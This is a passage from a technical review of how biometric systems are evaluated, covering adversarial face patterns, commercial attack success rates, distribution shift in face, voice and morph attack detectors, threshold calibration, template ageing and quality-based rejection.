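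In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) included the missing controls, which were unpainted faces and a random pattern. They painted 20 people's faces with stripes and chevrons, took 1,120 photographs and tested ten face models. The models recognised 99.5% of true matches without paint, 94.9% with the random pattern and 80.2% with the best optimised pattern. Paint itself therefore accounts for about 5 percentage points of the loss, and optimising the pattern accounts for about another 15.

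Results varied widely between models around the average. With the most effective pattern, one version of FaceNet recognised fewer than half of true matches, while one of the newer networks recognised 97%. A laboratory that tested only that version of FaceNet would have reported that the attack was highly effective.

Before painting anyone, Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to add the patterns to existing photographs. In that simulation, the models recognised only 26% of true matches with the best pattern, compared with 80% when it was painted on real faces. The three patterns they painted ranked in the same order in both tests, so the simulation was useful for choosing a pattern, but it greatly overestimated how well the pattern would work.

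The paint lowered similarity scores on real faces, but often not by enough to take them below the threshold. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and each person's were taken on the same day, so the scores started well above the threshold. With an older reference photograph or poor light, the same paint might cause many more misses. A stricter threshold would do the same, which may be why several participants reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they were wearing an optimised pattern. These reports are anecdotal, since nobody counted the attempts or tried the phones with random paint.

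Many physical attacks also have to get past an attack detector. According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), 3D adversarial masks in physical tests got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. Such masks can therefore work on real products, but a list of defeated systems doesn't include the number of attempts each one took.

### Overstated or understated

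The commercial results support the view that published rates overstate the threat. All four attacks succeeded less often against both services than in the usual test. Published attacks also tend to be tested on older networks. Alignment removed at least 90% of MI-FGSM's success on the three newer models, compared with 56% on the older ones. A published attack run unchanged against a commercial service will probably succeed much less often than its published rate.

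The opposing argument is that attackers will adapt an attack that fails. They can account for the alignment step when building it, try several face detectors, or test pictures on a service before using them. When Croft and colleagues varied the detector and resizing while building LowKey's examples, success against OpenCV's detector rose from 66% to 90%. Kim and colleagues used about 100 queries to Amazon's service to build adversarial faces from their own selfies, and these faces then passed verification on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder.

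This is a good argument against relying on the 13%, but it doesn't show that the published rates are too low. In these experiments, rebuilding the attacks closed most of the gap between predicted and actual success without reversing it. MI-FGSM's success on Face++ rose to about 57%, still below the 72% that the usual test had predicted for the original, and the face-weighted attack reached 89%, against a prediction of 100%. TIP-IM is the clearest case of a rate that was too low, and that was because the test didn't suit the attack. An attacker who can query the target itself and keep only what works might well exceed the published rates, but these experiments didn't measure that.

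For the bank, the evidence is thinner than either side suggests. The rebuilt attacks and the painted faces all concern evasion, but the thief needs to impersonate someone. Published impersonation rates are probably too high where they rely on the copied thresholds or on an FMR of 1%. None of these studies tried redesigning an impersonation attack to work at stricter thresholds, so it is unclear how much of the lost success an adaptive thief could regain.

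For evasion in the street, it may be more relevant to compare an optimised pattern with a scarf. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity. The pattern adds to the threat mainly where a covered face would attract attention or the system would refuse to process it.

A better experiment would test impersonation and evasion separately on several deployed services, at the thresholds their customers use. One team would submit examples from published attacks unchanged. A second team, knowing how face recognition systems usually prepare pictures, would adapt its attack using a fixed number of queries. Both would compare their pictures with other photographs of the people concerned. As controls, they would also submit unaltered pictures, pictures with random changes as large as the attack's and, in physical tests, pictures of people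 wearing plain coverings. The experiment would need several hundred subjects, because five or ten can't represent a service's customers.

Published rates would overstate the threat even from capable attackers if the adapting team's success rate stayed well below the laboratory rate on most services, and would understate it if the team's rate rose above the laboratory rate. The number of queries at which the team's rate passed the laboratory rate would be especially useful to a service's owner, who can limit queries but can't stop researchers from publishing better surrogates.

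## Resilience when conditions differ from the test

Honest customers can also submit selfies to a bank's identity check that are unlike any the vendor tested. One customer might apply at night by the light of a screen, another might use a phone released after the tests, and a third might have an identity card with a photo taken nine years ago. These are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers used to build or tune a system and the data it receives in use.

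The sensor may change, as when an agency replaces contact fingerprint readers with contactless cameras. *Ridgeformer* (2025) reports that contactless images suffer from blur, distorted perspective and weaker contrast between ridges and valleys. The lighting may change, or the capture procedure, for instance when an app replaces a member of staff. The new users may differ in age or ethnicity from the people in the test. Enrolled samples get older, and attackers switch to types of fake the developers never saw.

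Several conditions usually change at once. A new phone has a different camera and different software, and its buyers may be younger than a bank's other customers. To find out which change reduces accuracy, testers have to vary one at a time. *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tries this for iris attack detectors, with separate tests for an unfamiliar type of fake, dataset and part of the light spectrum. The dataset test still changes the sensors and the people together.

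### The old threshold and the best threshold

Let $E_c(T)$ be a system's error rate in condition $c$ at threshold $T$, and let $T_0$ be the threshold its owner chose beforehand. For attack detectors, researchers often use the half total error rate (HTER), the average of APCER and BPCER. The error at the old threshold is $E_c(T_0)$. If a tester has labelled data from the new condition, they can also find the threshold $T_c$ that suits it best, and the error after retuning is $E_c(T_c)$. The other two measures are the ratio of these errors and the worst result in any condition:

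$$\rho_c = \frac{E_c(T_0)}{E_c(T_c)} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{worst}} = \max_c E_c(T_0)$$

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal. It is a retuned error, because finding that threshold takes labelled data from the new condition, which the owner of a working system doesn't have.

Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 4 for genuine selfies and on 0 for fakes. At a threshold of 2, it rejects 2.3% of genuine selfies and accepts 2.3% of fakes. A new phone's camera then lowers every score by 1.5. At the old threshold, the detector rejects about 31% of genuine selfies and accepts almost no fakes, for an HTER of about 15%. A tester who retunes on pictures from the new phone will move the threshold to 0.5 and measure 2.3% for both errors again. The tester would then miss that a system still using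 the old threshold stops almost a third of the new phone's owners from opening an account.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, found much the same with a leading detector of fake voices. Its EER was 0.21% on test recordings from the challenge that had supplied its training data. They kept the threshold from that test and ran the detector on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech from the internet. It rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech and accepted 0.3% of the fakes, for an HTER of 39.5%. The EER on In-the-Wild was 11.2%, which suggests a weakened but usable system. The HTER was about 3.5 times as high. On a second dataset, the EER was 7.9% and the HTER was 17.1%, a ratio of about 2.2.

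The shift harmed the detector in two ways here. It made real and fake speech harder to tell apart, which raised the EER and which no threshold can fix. It also moved the scores, which a better threshold could have corrected. The ratio measures only the second effect, so a low ratio doesn't always mean the detector works well. For example, a detector that can't tell real speech from fake at all has an error of 50% at any threshold, and therefore a ratio of 1.

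### Nine attack detectors in a dark booth

Howard and colleagues published the most useful test of lighting and capture procedure in February 2026. It covered nine passive detectors from different vendors, and eight of the detectors were already in operational use. The vendors set their own thresholds, aiming for a BPCER of 1%.

The 634 volunteers took selfies with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. About half of them did so in a booth, where a staff member guided them and could ask for another picture. The booth had either office light (600 to 650 lux) or almost none (20 lux or less). All the volunteers also used an app that checked and took the picture automatically, in light as bright as the office setting but warmer and more frontal. If a detector gave no answer, Howard and colleagues counted that as an error. The table gives each system's BPCER, which had to stay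 below 3%, on its worst phone.

| System | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Systems below 3% | 78% | 44% | 11% |

No system was retuned between scenarios, so these are errors at the original threshold. System C made no errors in office light or with the app, but in low light it rejected 66% of genuine users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung. A bank that tested it in low light on the Samsung alone would have found only a small problem.

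A system can exceed the 3% limit by chance. With about 300 pictures per phone in the booth, a system with a true BPCER of 2% on every phone would exceed the limit on at least one of the three phones roughly a third of the time, if results on the phones were independent. Systems A and I, at 5% in low light, may therefore be little worse than System G. Chance can't explain the results of 25% and above.

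To estimate the general effect of each scenario, Howard and colleagues fitted a mixed model. If $p_{jks}$ is the chance that system $j$ on phone $k$ rejects a genuine user in scenario $s$, then

$$\log\frac{p_{jks}}{1-p_{jks}} = \beta_0 + v_j + v_{jk} + \beta_s$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of an error. $\beta_0$ is the value for a typical system in office light, $v_j$ is system $j$'s difference from that value, and $v_{jk}$ is a further adjustment for each phone. $\beta_s$ is the effect of the scenario, which is zero for office light. The model is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed effect for each scenario but treats the systems and phones as random draws from a wider population.

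The estimate of $\beta_0$ was −4.27, which corresponds to a BPCER of 1.4%, or odds of 0.014/0.986 = 0.0142. For low light, $\beta_s$ was 1.40, so low light multiplied the odds of an error by $e^{1.40}$, or about 4.06. This raises the odds to 0.0576 and the BPCER to 0.0576/1.0576, or about 5.4%. Automatic capture doubled the odds, which raises the typical system's BPCER to 2.8%, just inside the limit. Quadrupling the odds roughly quadruples the error rate only when errors are rare; it would raise an error rate of 20% to about 50%.

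BPCER varied even more between vendors than between lighting conditions. In office light, a system one standard deviation better or worse than the typical one would have a BPCER of 0.3% or 6.3%, and the same difference between phones would give 0.5% or 3.9%.

The model gives each system its own baseline error rate but assumes that darkness multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor for all of them. The table doesn't support this assumption. System C went from 0% to 66% on its worst phone, while System B did better in the dark than in office light. The fourfold figure is a fair average for these nine products, but it is a poor predictor of how darkness would affect another product.

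The test included only genuine users, so it doesn't show whether darkness also helps fakes get through. But Howard and colleagues describe an indirect risk to security. Genuine users far outnumber attackers, so an owner whose detector rejects customers in the evening will be tempted to loosen the threshold, and a looser threshold lets in more fakes in daylight too.

### Face detectors on a dataset they have never seen

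Academic researchers study shift mostly with stored images. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, they train a detector on all but one of several datasets, test it on the remaining one, and repeat for each dataset. For faces, *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) describes the usual four datasets, which are MSU-MFSD, Idiap Replay-Attack, CASIA-FASD and OULU-NPU. They date from 2012 to 2017, and their attacks are mainly printed photos and screens.

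Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, adapted a large pretrained image model to detect presentation attacks and fixed its threshold on development data. When trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth, the model had a mean half total error rate (HTER) of 3.74%. When trained on only one, it had a mean of 11.36% over the twelve possible pairs of training and test datasets. Adding the larger CelebA-Spoof dataset to the three lowered the mean to 2.35%, compared with 3.45% for a simpler training method on the same data. The variety of the training data therefore mattered more than the new method.

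A mean HTER of 3.74% is an average over the two kinds of error and over the datasets, so a detector could achieve it while missing 7.5% of attacks and rejecting no genuine users. The datasets are also public, and Howard and colleagues warn that commercial developers can train on them.

Researchers also differ on whether to retune. *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025) requires the threshold to come from the training dataset's development data and allows no calibration or retraining afterwards. *Compact Vision Models for Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reports results on unfamiliar fakes and degraded images with one unchanged threshold, and gives the EER separately. Reporting both is better practice because it shows whether the threshold still works and how well the model still separates real irises from fakes.

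### Fake voices from outside the training data

ASVspoof, a series of challenges for detectors of fake speech, has always tested them on new types of attack. Its latest round, ASVspoof 5, drew 53 teams. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe a test set with 16 attacks absent from the training data and with speakers who used their own recording equipment. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports that the best equal error rate among teams that could use outside data was 2.59%, compared with 29.12% for a standard baseline.

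After the challenge, four of the five best teams in that category ran the same systems on samples of 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings from other datasets.

| Test data | Lowest EER of the four | Highest EER of the four |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.30% | 4.33% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.40% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019, logical access | 16.27% | 26.63% |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 13.13% | 25.57% |
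| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 10.63% | 14.87% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.85% | 14.71% |

All of these figures are EERs, which are calculated with a new threshold for each dataset. With a single threshold fixed in advance, the systems' error rates could well be much higher, as they were for Zhou and Wang's detector.

Detectors made the most errors on data from 2019 and 2021, not on the newest fakes. In ASVspoof 5, teams that could train only on the challenge's own data had the most difficulty detecting fakes made with MaryTTS, an old program that joins pieces of recorded speech, but teams with pretrained speech models found them among the easiest to detect. A bank therefore can't assume that a detector that catches this year's voice clones will also catch ones from ten years ago.

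Detectors trained on old data also perform poorly on new fakes. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* reports EERs of roughly 19% to 39% on newer datasets for detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. One design had an EER of 3.54% on a newer dataset when it was trained on the same kind of data, and 23.78% when it was trained on ASVspoof 2019. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) had already concluded that detectors generalised poorly across source datasets.

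Adding training data helps only up to a point. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on different combinations of challenge data and tested it on 14 datasets. Its EER on all the recordings combined was 15.2% after training on ASVspoof 5 alone, 12.7% with the 2015 data added, and 14.1% with the 2019 data added as well.

Compression can change genuine speech too. The hardest recordings in ASVspoof 5 were compressed with Encodec, which uses a neural network to shrink audio files. Wang and colleagues note that such compression can leave traces similar to those of synthetic speech. If phone services adopt this kind of compression, a detector could start to reject honest callers even though neither the callers nor the attackers have changed.

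### Morph detectors and printed passport photos

Some countries still accept passport photos on paper, which an official then scans. Ngan and Grother warned in their guide that printing and scanning can remove traces of morphing. In October, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) measured this effect in *Printed and Scanned*. They printed and scanned 204 genuine portraits and 5,483 morphs from six morphing methods, then ran eight detectors trained only on digital images on the scans.

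The average EER rose from 11.00% to 41.85%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The EER of the best detector, SelfMAD++, rose from 1.06% to 7.27%. That of FD-MAD, which the same three researchers had developed, rose from 5.10% to 77.51%. On four of the six kinds of morph, FD-MAD's EER was close to 100%, meaning it scored almost every genuine photo as more likely to be a morph than almost every actual morph. Reversing its decisions would help with those four kinds but make it worse than chance on the other two.

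These errors remain after retuning the threshold, so a new threshold would not fix the detectors. A better scanner probably wouldn't either, because scanning at 600 dots per inch instead of 300 changed the average error by only 0.13 percentage points, and a second scanner gave about 39%. But Paulo and colleagues used only one printer, and other printers or types of paper might harm detection more or less.

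The morphs still worked as attacks after printing. With thresholds set for a false match rate of 0.1%, four face matchers matched at least 81% of the printed morphs of every kind to both people whose faces were blended. For one matcher and one kind of morph, the share rose from 71% before printing to 89% after. Paulo and colleagues suggest that printing smooths away the fine traces that detectors need but keeps the broader features that matchers use.

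In an earlier NIST test, printing mostly caused false alarms on genuine photos, which would at least send more photos to a human reviewer. FD-MAD instead missed more morphs, so an agency has to check whether its own detector becomes more prone to false alarms or to missed morphs.

### Why a false match rate drifts

Matchers have the same problem with thresholds, since false matches come from the extreme top of the range of impostor scores. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve and a new population raises them all by half a standard deviation. The FMR then rises by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. An FMR of 1 in 100 becomes 3.4 times as high, 1 in 10,000 becomes 6.4 times as high, and 1 in a million becomes more than ten times as high.

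Biometric Update reports that, in the 2024 results of DHS's selfie-matching test, systems were supposed to have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Even with randomly paired impostors, four of the 14 systems had at least three times the target rate, and five had a third of it or less. A rate that is too low is also a fault, because the system rejects genuine users to achieve a lower rate than its owner asked for.

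The obvious remedy is to recalibrate on pictures from the place of use, but privacy law can make these hard to get. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) examines whether computer-generated faces could replace such pictures at European borders. The EU's Entry/Exit System sets accuracy targets for its central matching service but does not specify how member states should choose thresholds for their own checks.

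Apila used one small face model and two sets of synthetic people. For a target false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, the threshold was 0.492 on the first set and 0.640 on the second. Applying the first set's threshold to the second set gave an actual FMR of 2.39%, or 24 times the target. For a target of 0.001%, the actual FMR was 132 times the target.

Both thresholds were too strict for real photographs because the synthetic faces resembled each other too much. Pairs of different synthetic people had an average similarity of 0.107 in one set and 0.199 in the other, compared with 0.015 for real people. This did little harm on carefully posed portraits, where the first threshold gave an FMR of 0.0007% and no missed matches. On photographs with varied light and expressions, the second threshold rejected 28% of true matches at the 0.1% target and 68% at the 0.001% target. Some of those misses are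 due to the harder pictures rather than the strict threshold, and Apila did not calibrate on real photographs to separate the two causes.

The choice also affected security against morphs. At the same nominal FMR of 0.1%, 73% of morphs matched both contributors under one threshold and 14% under the other. Apila recommends using synthetic faces only to set an initial threshold, then checking it on real local data and adding a safety margin.

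A bank that is allowed to use its customers' pictures can do this check fairly easily. Comparing each selfie with other customers' cards produces millions of pairs, nearly all of which show two different people. The bank would need to remove the rare customers who have two accounts, since pairing a selfie from one account with the card from the other would produce the highest scores.

Recalibrating an attack detector is harder, because the bank has few confirmed attacks, though sometimes the fault is simple. In ASVspoof 5, the top-ranked system among teams that could use outside data produced scores between 0 and 1. The organisers had preset the threshold at about −0.64 for scores expressed as log-likelihood ratios, which the rules encouraged but didn't require. Every recording scored above the threshold, so the system would have accepted every fake. Wang and colleagues converted each score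 $y$ to $\log(y/(1-y))$, which greatly improved the system's decisions.

This conversion did not change the EER. Zhou and Wang prove that no change that keeps the scores in the same order can affect it, because each possible threshold still splits the recordings into the same two groups. The EER therefore can't be used to detect bad calibration, and it doesn't improve when someone fixes the calibration.

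Zhou and Wang also tried seven corrections that need no labels. The most successful assumed that the top quarter of scores came from genuine speech and the bottom quarter from fakes, then set the threshold between them. On In-the-Wild, where 63% of recordings were genuine, it cut the share of genuine speech rejected from 78.7% to 47.3%. In the second dataset, 96% of recordings were fake, so both quarters were mostly fakes, and the corrected detector accepted everything. None of the seven reliably helped on both datasets. An attacker might be able to cause this failure deliberately by flooding a service with fakes, so an owner should be wary of any detector that recalibrates itself on live traffic.

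### Records that grow old

Ageing affects only comparisons between samples from the same person, so the false non-match rate (FNMR) rises while the false match rate (FMR) stays about the same. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) found that similarity scores declined gradually with time since the first picture, for both commercial and open-source algorithms. Errors can grow faster than the scores fall. Suppose same-person scores follow a bell curve whose mean starts three standard deviations above the threshold and falls by a tenth of a standard deviation a year. The FNMR would be 0.13% at first, 2.3% after ten years and 16% after twenty.

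Ageing is now a small problem for adults with the best algorithms, which in NIST's tests missed only 0.19% of matches between mugshots taken at least 12 years apart. It is a severe problem for young children. In *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026), the best of four matchers accepted only 47.55% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 0.1% in the first follow-up session, and results got worse over two years. Irises seem much more stable. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (2025) reports evidence of permanence in children, based on false non-match rates for each six-month interval since enrolment. For intervals with no errors, the study used the rule of three, under which 100 error-free comparisons are still consistent with a false non-match rate of up to 3%.

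*Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (2025) discusses periodic re-enrolment as a countermeasure. This works if the bank first confirms that the person re-enrolling is the customer. Otherwise an impostor could use re-enrolment to replace the customer's record with one of their own face.

### The average or the worst condition

Once a system has an error rate for each condition, somebody has to summarise them. For genuine users, the natural summary is an average weighted by how often each condition occurs. Take Systems C and H from the lighting test, and suppose a bank's customers use the three phones equally. With automatic capture, C rejected nobody and H rejected 5.7% on average. In low light, C rejected 36% and H 3.3%. If one selfie in ten comes from a dark room, C turns away 3.6% of customers and H about 5.4%, although C's worst result is 66% and H's is 8%. C remains the better choice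 until about 15% of selfies come from dark rooms. (This assumes that the app would do no worse in the dark than the staff did, which nobody tested.)

The average reflects the bank's overall results but not every customer's experience. Someone with an iPhone who can apply only at night would face the 66% rate on every attempt, so the bank should also publish the result for the worst condition and offer those customers another way to apply.

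For attacks, the error rate under the worst condition is the right summary, because the attacker chooses the room and the phone as well as the type of fake. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall EER of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, but the rate ranges from 0.48% to 7.74% by type of attack and from 2.88% to 4.48% by type of compression. The EER for the worst type of attack is more than twice the overall figure.

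Worst-condition figures depend on which conditions the testers tried. Adding conditions can worsen the figure but never improve it, so a vendor who tests two will usually look better than one who tests nine. If Howard and colleagues had left out the dark booth, System C's worst-condition BPCER would have been 0%.

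## Whether a system degrades gracefully

A bank might accept that its selfie check makes more errors on blurred pictures if the errors increase gradually as the blur gets worse and the app asks for another picture when one is too poor to use. While resilience concerns how far the error rate rises in new conditions, graceful degradation concerns whether it rises gradually or suddenly, whether the system detects that something is wrong, and whether it then turns away genuine customers or lets in impostors.

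Suppose a tester keeps the threshold fixed and measures the false non-match rate (FNMR) of two face matchers at six levels of blur.

| Blur level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher A | 1% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 9% | 11% | 6% |
| Matcher B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 31% | 6% |

A and B have the same mean, but A gets steadily worse while B gets much worse only at level 5. B is the better choice if the app can detect level 5 blur and ask for a new picture, because its FNMR then stays at 1%. If the app can't, B will reject almost a third of the customers who send such pictures, and the bank could not have predicted this from B's results at milder levels.

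### Measuring the curve

Let $E(s)$ be the error rate at severity $s$, $S$ the greatest severity in the test, and $L$ the highest error rate the owner will tolerate. Two numbers summarise the curve, the severity at which the error rate first exceeds the limit and the area under the curve divided by its length:

$$s_L = \min\{s : E(s) > L\} \qquad\qquad \bar{E} = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S E(s)\,ds$$

With a few evenly spaced levels, a plain mean can replace the integral, as in the table. Neither the mean nor the level at which a system exceeds the limit is enough to detect a collapse. A and B have equal means, and with a limit of 6%, B looks better because it exceeds the limit at level 5 and A does so at level 3. The largest rise between neighbouring levels separates them, at 2 percentage points for A and 30 for B. All of these numbers depend on where the test stops, so a tester who stopped at level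 4 would have found B perfectly stable.

Severity should also be measured in a unit that is comparable across pictures. NIST divides the width of the blur by the distance between the eyes, because a blur of the same width in pixels destroys more detail in a small face. Similarity scores between pictures of the same person fall as this ratio increases.

A severity curve covers only the kind of damage the tester varied. For the morph detectors Paulo and colleagues tested, a curve for scanner resolution would have looked flat, although printing and scanning had already ruined the performance of most of them.

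### Sunglasses and blur together

In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024), Tian, Wu and colleagues tested the combined effect of two kinds of damage. They searched for 575 women and 575 men among older, mugshot-quality photographs of the same people, and counted how often the top match was someone else. The table gives the results for AdaFace, an openly available matcher.

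| Change to the searched picture | Wrong person first, women | Wrong person first, men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses | 0.52% | 0% |
| Blur | 0.17% | 0% |
| Low resolution (37 by 37 pixels) | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses and blur | 4.52% | 1.57% |
| Sunglasses and low resolution | 3.30% | 0.87% |

Sunglasses alone caused errors for three women and blur alone for one, but the two together caused errors for 26. The combined effect on the scores was much closer to the sum of the separate effects. A search succeeds when the right person's best score is higher than everyone else's. For women, sunglasses shifted the margin between those scores by 0.191, blur by 0.194, and both together by 0.370.

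Error rates can multiply even when the effects of damage on scores only add up, because an error occurs only when the margin falls below zero. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve whose mean starts 3.7 standard deviations above zero, and each kind of damage lowers the mean by one standard deviation. The error rate rises from 0.01% to 0.35% with one kind of damage and 4.5% with two, close to what Tian and colleagues measured for women. A third would raise it to 24%. This model is rough, but it explains why a system can pass a separate test for each kind of damage and still fail on a real surveillance picture, which usually has several kinds.

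The measured rates probably understate the effect of sunglasses, because the gallery was small and an app added the sunglasses. On another dataset, real sunglasses lowered scores more than the app's did. Adding sunglasses to the gallery photographs as well recovered between 28% and 38% of the lost margin without retraining the matcher. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) found another large drop when several difficulties were combined. In its simulated line-ups of synthetic faces, the matcher FaceNet was right only 63% of the time on faces with large head rotations, glasses and masks.

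### Misses or wrong names

Two studies of police-style pictures seem to disagree about the effect of poor image quality. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) found that it leads to more wrong identifications. The top match was the wrong person for more than 1% of women at the strongest blur they tested, and for more than 10% when they shrank the picture to 28 by 28 pixels. They describe a point at which matching "breaks" and errors increase dramatically. All three of their matchers behaved this way, including two whose training took image quality into account.

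Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, found that false matches were most common when images were close to their original quality and generally became rarer as quality fell. Misses rose as quality fell, most steeply with blur and low resolution. They generated synthetic faces, then changed the contrast, brightness, blur, pose or resolution one step at a time. Each search compared a face with a gallery of 167, and about half of the searches were for people not in the gallery.

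The two results are compatible because the systems made decisions differently. Damage lowers the right person's score and, in Bhatta and colleagues' tests, hardly changes strangers' scores. Their search always returned the top match, so once the right person's score fell below a stranger's, the system gave a wrong name. Cuellar and colleagues used a fixed threshold, so a weakened score usually meant that the search returned nobody. Returning nobody is much safer for an innocent person who resembles the suspect, as the wrongful arrests after face searches suggest, but police also miss more of the people they are looking for.

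A threshold doesn't prevent false matches under every kind of image damage. Cuellar and colleagues found that low contrast or excessive brightness could still produce many false matches, and in some of Grother's examples, false matches became more common as the head turned. Cuellar and colleagues also found that Black people, especially Black women, tended to have more false matches. As pictures got worse, this gap narrowed, but the gaps in misses widened, to the disadvantage of women and of Black and Asian people.

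Cuellar and colleagues report that their highest false match rate was about a twentieth of their highest miss rate. False matches would be more common relative to misses in a police database, which is far larger than their gallery. Their miss rates may also be too low, because each searched picture was an edited copy of a generated face, with no ageing or change of camera.

Neither study tested whether a complete system would have refused the worst pictures. Bhatta and colleagues supplied faces they had already located and aligned, and Cuellar and colleagues set the software to continue even when it found no face. This was a sensible way to draw the whole curve, but a deployed system that stops when it finds no face would avoid some of these errors.

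### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark applies a fixed set of artificial defects, such as noise and motion blur, at graded severities. *AGVBench* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applied 19 such defects to infrared images of palm and finger veins. Recognition collapsed even at the lowest severity from a standard test for ordinary photographs, so the researchers added two milder levels. The table shows how often several models identified the right palm in one dataset. ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 are general-purpose network designs, and PuzzleMix is a way of training on blended images.

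| Model | Clean | Mildest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 85.6% | 77.0% | 59.3% | 30.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.3% | 77.6% | 67.1% | 42.5% |
| ResNet18 with PuzzleMix | 95.3% | 89.5% | 73.3% | 38.0% |
| ResNet18 with noise in training | 85.2% | 79.5% | 66.7% | 44.4% |

The first model loses about 9, 18 and 29 percentage points in successive steps. The growing losses may partly reflect how the designers spaced the levels, which have no common unit. The changes in ranking are more informative. ResNet18 beats MobileNetV2 on clean images but loses to it at every level of damage. On clean images, PuzzleMix does about ten points better than training on noise, but it does worse at the strongest level of damage. Training on noise had an advantage here because noise is also among the 19 defects, so a buyer can't assume that it would help as much with smudges or bad positioning.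 In a separate test that hid up to half of each image, models trained on images with patches cut out or replaced did best.

When a system's accuracy collapses, it can refuse to answer instead of giving wrong answers, provided its confidence falls too. Li and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on clean images from another palm dataset. ResNet18 trained with MixUp, a simpler blending method, was right 95.3% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 31 percentage points. Most of that gap must be underconfidence, because a model that is wrong on only 4.7% of images can be overconfident by at most 4.7 points on this measure, although Li and colleagues describe many models of this kind as overconfident. An owner who rejected every answer below 90% confidence would therefore probably reject many correct ones. Nobody measured how confidence changed on damaged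 images, which matters more for safe failure.

### Refusing the worst pictures

Most systems check a sample's quality before matching it. Ngan (2021) takes several meanings of "quality" from an ISO/IEC standard. Character is the quality of the source itself, such as a worn fingertip. Fidelity is how closely the sample resembles its source, and utility is how much the sample is likely to help or harm recognition. A quality check needs to predict utility, which people can't always judge by eye. A sharp picture of someone in dark glasses can look excellent, but in Tian and colleagues' tests the glasses harmed the scores about as much as heavy blur.

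The error-versus-discard curve tests these predictions. The tester gives each comparison the lower of its two samples' quality scores, refuses the share $r$ of comparisons with the lowest scores, and recalculates the error rate for the rest:

$$\text{FNMR}(r) = \frac{\text{false non-matches among the comparisons kept}}{\text{all comparisons kept}}$$

For example, a bank might have 1,000 selfies from genuine customers, of which the matcher rejects 50.

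| Selfies refused | False non-matches among them | FNMR of the rest | Customers who fail at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 20 | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 30 | 2.2% | 12.0% |
| 200 | 38 | 1.5% | 21.2% |

A perfect quality score would have brought the FNMR to zero after 50 refusals, and random scores would have left it at about 5%. A bank should also ask for the figures in the last column, which aren't part of the curve. Refusing 100 selfies more than halves the FNMR, but it also more than doubles the share of customers who have to try again, because 70 of the refused selfies would have matched.

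Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms*, summarise the curve by the area under part of it, such as the part up to a discard rate of 20%. They advise against going beyond about 30%, because no real system would reject so many samples and because the error rate can rise to nearly 100% when few comparisons remain. They also found that a quality score can suit one kind of picture and not another. Of the five quality algorithms they compared, SER-FIQ came last on Labeled Faces in the Wild but practically tied for first on a collection of tiny faces.

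The curve can also measure something other than recognition. *A Quantitative Method for Shoulder Presentation Evaluation in Biometric Identity Documents* (2025) used one to test how well an algorithm's judgments of which portraits broke the rules matched people's. A good result would show that the algorithm can enforce the rules, but not that it can predict matching errors.

The main public test is NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*. It compares border photographs with visa-like portraits, using 15 accurate matchers and a threshold that gives an FNMR of 1%. It then recalculates the FNMR after each quality algorithm has removed the worst 1% or 5% of the border photographs. An ideal algorithm would eliminate every error by removing 1%. For kiosk photographs, which include more very poor images, NIST removes 20%. It finds that the algorithms are better at identifying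 the least recognisable photographs than a larger group of moderately bad ones.

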